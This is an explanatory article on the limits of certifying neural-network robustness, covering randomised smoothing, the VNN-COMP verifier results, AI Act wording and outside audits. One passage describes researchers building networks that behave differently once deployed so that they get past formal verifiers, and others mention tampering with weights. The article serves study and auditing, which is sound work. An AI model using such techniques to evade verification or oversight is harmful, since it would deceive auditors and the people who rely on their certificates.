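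This supports the broader idea that accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, even among networks with the same architecture. It does not confirm the claim about almost identical weights, because Le and Cao did not compare the networks' weights, and different seeds normally lead to quite different ones. The program also had a limit of five minutes per input, so it may have failed on some inputs because it ran out of time, not because the network was unstable there.

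Le and Cao also split the 100 inputs into halves and compared the networks' scores. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so fifty inputs were enough to show which networks would do well on the other fifty. Testing robustness directly distinguished networks that accuracy could not. On a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. For most sizes of change, the standard deviation of the networks' scores on this task was about 6 points, or only three inputs in fifty, so chance may explain much of the weaker correlation.

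## What follows for certification, auditing and regulation

A regulator might ask developers for certificates instead of test scores, because a certificate covers every change to an input up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has tested. Tyukin argues that certificates are much harder to provide than a regulator might expect.

### Counting the conditions to check

In his May 2025 slides, Tyukin contrasts finding a classifier with verifying one. For many types of model, the number of ways the model can divide m data points into two classes grows only as a power of m. For example, if no three points in a plane lie on one line, a straight line can split them into class A and class B in m² − m + 2 ways. For 100 points that is 9,902 ways, out of about 10³⁰ possible ways, so a learning method has a manageable number of options.

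However, infinitely many lines produce each split. They classify all 100 points the same way but differ elsewhere, and some pass much closer to the points than others. An auditor receives one line and has to check it under every condition that matters, including conditions absent from the training and test data. The number of such conditions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a system has 20 inputs and 10 settings of each matter, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a million a second would take about 3 million years.

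Often the data for these checks do not exist, and Tyukin calls such missing data "dark data". For example, a hospital's diagnostic system may be given a patient with a combination of illnesses that no hospital has on record. A certificate does not help in this case, because it covers only a small region around an existing input. Tyukin adds that a network that is stable on one task will be unstable on a large set of others, so a developer who uses a certified network for a new task needs new certificates.

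The 10²⁰ combinations are too many to check one at a time, but a proof may still be possible. A single calculation can sometimes show that a network's answer is constant over a region, even one containing infinitely many points.

### A certificate from random noise

Tyukin's example of a certificate that takes a lot of computation is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier, g. To classify an input x with g, the user makes many copies of x, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and takes the most common answer.

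Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer after any change to x shorter than

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With two classes the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

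The case of a flat boundary shows where the formula comes from. If x lies at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy of x stays on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ), and the formula returns exactly d. The theorem establishes that a flat boundary is the worst case, meaning that for the same p_A, no other shape lets a smaller change to x alter the answer of g.

The auditor has to run the model on many noisy copies because the auditor doesn't know p_A exactly and has to estimate it. If all N copies get the same answer, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/N). For two classes, this bound gives the following distances.

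| Noisy copies | p_A is at least | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 4.83σ |

Each hundredfold increase in computation adds only a little over one σ to the certified distance. A larger σ would extend the distance in proportion, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. The typical length of the noise in n dimensions is σ√n, or about 55σ for CIFAR-10 images. The original classifier must therefore tolerate noise about 15 times as long as the largest change that 100,000 copies can certify. For ImageNet images the ratio is about 100. The method can work only because networks withstand random noise much better than targeted changes.

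The certificate also applies to the smoothed network g, not to the original network f, so the owner has to run f many times for every answer. The certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. In the cube construction of the 2023 theorem, almost all noisy copies of a corner fall outside the cube, so smoothing the unstable network would give a stable but wrong answer at that corner.

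### What verification tools can prove

Other tools calculate limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, and split the region into smaller pieces when the limits are too loose. An annual competition compares these tools. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Of the problems it solved in 2026, it proved the property being checked in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The difference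 between the two years' totals does not measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 groups of problems to 24.

The results vary a good deal with the type of network.

| Problems in 2026 | Values per input | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Large ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
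| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The control problems require a guarantee over every state the system can be in, a much stronger requirement than stability near a few chosen inputs. Such proofs succeed with two to six values per input, which is consistent with Tyukin's point about dimension. For the image classifiers, each proof covers only a small region around one picture, and some of the ImageNet problems allow changes to a single pixel.

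Even small networks can be hard to verify. The transformers, a type of network that also underlies language models, are tiny, yet α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of the 200 problems within the 100-second limit. The designers had removed the easy cases, so this overstates the difficulty. Another tool reported proofs for all 200. A mistaken proof could easily have escaped notice, because the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had also removed every image on which their own attack succeeded. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal.

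The largest network in both years had 138 million parameters. Sutton and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4 models have around a trillion, about 7,000 times as many.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes the networks less accurate. In one group of problems from 2026 that used such networks, one network classified 83.54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could certify correct answers for 66.04% of the test images when each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design reached 57.19% accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. Across six networks, 5% of 60,000 attempts were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

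The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Good verification software evidently takes fewer resources to write than it used to, which eases the shortage Tyukin describes but does not remove the exponential growth.

### Proofs about a model and the machine that runs it

A proof about a network usually treats it as a mathematical function computed with exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In a common 64-bit format with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Hardware that processes parts of a sum in parallel may add them in a different order each time.

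Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier's result can be correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the deployed one. They also built networks that behaved differently once deployed, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the difference. Because they designed the networks to do this, the experiment shows that a hostile supplier could get such a network past a verifier, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary certified networks fail.

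The competition organisers ran into a milder version of the problem without an attacker. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, the wrong answers they attributed to one tool rose from 55 to 437. In 2026, the organisers checked all counterexamples with the same software versions. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the verdicts reproducible, but borderline cases still depend on the details of the computation.

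Szász and colleagues conclude that verification has to include the deployment environment. If so, a certificate that a regulator can rely on would have to name the hardware and software as well as the model. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a possible alternative.

### Regulation without numbers

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or performance. Bastounis and colleagues quote this duty from amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The final Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Article 15 keeps nearly the same wording and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address "where appropriate". Tyukin's slides include a related duty, to achieve "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness,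 and cybersecurity".

None of these passages gives a number. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that anyone who imposes "generically-worded, unquantified" rules on AI reliability must acknowledge the inevitability results. This is a modest demand, and they do not oppose regulation. The word "appropriate" allows a standard that developers can meet, but some classifiers provably could not comply with a rule that no adversarial example may exist.

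A quantified rule might specify the data, the size of the change and a minimum certified accuracy. Whether a network passes would depend heavily on the values chosen. For example, none of the CIFAR-10 networks in that group would meet a minimum of 70%, even for changes of 2/255.

The survey also raises a problem with rules that require explanations. There is no plausible explanation for classifying the peacock as a scorpion, and researchers have shown that attackers can manipulate the algorithms that generate explanations.

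Numerical analysts such as Higham see instability as a case of ill-conditioning, in which a small change to a calculation's input causes a large change in its result. The survey gives a limit on how much a neural network can enlarge a change. Each layer can enlarge it by at most the norm of its weight matrix times the steepest slope of its activation function, and multiplying these factors gives the limit for the whole network. For ten ReLU layers whose weight matrices have norm 2, the limit is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

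This limit provides a certificate of stability that takes little computation. If the scores of the top two classes differ by m and the network magnifies any change to its input by at most a factor of K, no input change shorter than m/(√2 × K) can reverse their order. For m = 1 and K = 1,024, that is about 0.0007. The bound describes the worst case, so a particular input may tolerate much larger changes, and training the network to have a smaller K can reduce its accuracy. Still, the bound gives developers a measure of instability that they could report.

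Hansen studies an earlier question, whether any algorithm can train a suitable network. In *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) expect a theory of when AI can be trained to shape political and legal decisions in the coming decades, and to affect markets for the technology. If they are right, a regulator cannot assume that a requirement can be met in practice just because a network that satisfies it exists.

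### Certifying a model that changes

Tyukin leaves open the possibility of reliable AI. In the slides, the main weakness is the current practice of training without assumptions about the data, and the limits apply to static settings and to models with a fixed architecture. Tyukin suggests that new forms of learning, "dynamics", or both might overcome these limits.

Assumptions about the data can help. In the cube construction, a developer who knew about the gap between the classes could rule out the unstable network by requiring a margin around every training point.

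The most developed proposal for models that change is the corrector. Sutton and colleagues consider a language model that may already be certified when someone discovers an error, and they aim for corrections that the owner can undo one at a time.

Whether this makes certification easier depends on the kind of change. A certificate describes a fixed model, so after any change someone has to show that it still applies. For a simple corrector that can be easy. Suppose a certificate covers every point within distance r of x, and the corrector is a single ReLU neuron with weights w and threshold b that acts on the same values. Within that region, the neuron's weighted sum is at most

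w·x + r‖w‖.

If an added neuron's weighted input never exceeds its threshold b in the certified region, the neuron outputs zero there and the old certificate still holds. Retraining changes weights throughout the network and generally requires new proofs. A corrector in feature space falls between the two, because the owner also needs a limit on how far the features can move.

Adaptation also offers a different kind of guarantee. If a model has k isolated faults and its owner repairs each one after its first failure, the model will fail at most k times. This guarantee depends on somebody noticing each failure, and it does not protect the people affected by those first failures. Frequent updates also give an attacker more opportunities to tamper with the model. The theorems do not cover adaptive models, but that does not prove such models safe.

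Tyukin also thinks the difficulty of verification could be useful in security and access control, much as a password protects an account because trying every possibility takes too long. Bastounis and colleagues describe tools that already use instability itself for protection. Fawkes makes invisible changes to a person's photographs so that a face recognition system trained on them misidentifies that person in normal pictures. Glaze makes it harder for image generators to copy an artist's style.

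### Influence and objections

The clearest sign of policy influence is a contribution to a British government consultation on data policy, listed in the fellowship record published by UKRI. The record also lists a contribution to professional practice through the Trauma Audit Research Network. Neither entry mentions a rule or standard based on the theorems. According to the record, researchers had an "intense debate" about the meaning of stability after a 2023 lecture in Eindhoven, which led to a joint proposal for a doctoral project. The project team supplied these accounts, so they are evidence of interest, not an independent assessment.

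Pal, Sulam and Vidal object that natural data may be too concentrated for the impossibility theorems to apply, and this matters for certification too. In the competition, tools proved many networks stable around particular inputs, which also counts against a broad reading of Tyukin's thesis. These results do not contradict the theorems, which allow for stable networks and for stable regions within unstable ones.

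The survey and the UKRI record both acknowledge a gap between theory and practice. The survey covers only small changes to the inputs of image classifiers, so for language models the argument rests mainly on the 2024 work on editing, which concerns changes to the model.

### What outside auditors could check

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The implications of Tyukin's argument for these auditors are inferred from the research and are not recommendations by Tyukin or his colleagues.

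Auditors who only run test prompts face the sampling limits described earlier. Even if 3 million random prompts produced no failures, a model that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Nothing the competition tools have demonstrated comes close to certifying a whole model of this size.

With access to the weights, auditors could search for weak points directly and compare the deployed model with a trusted copy. They could also examine who can change the deployed model. Sutton and colleagues warn that using a language model means trusting everyone, and every computer, with past access to its weights. Auditors may therefore learn more about the risk of tampering from a company's internal controls than from another million test prompts. Their findings would apply only to the version and deployment they examined.
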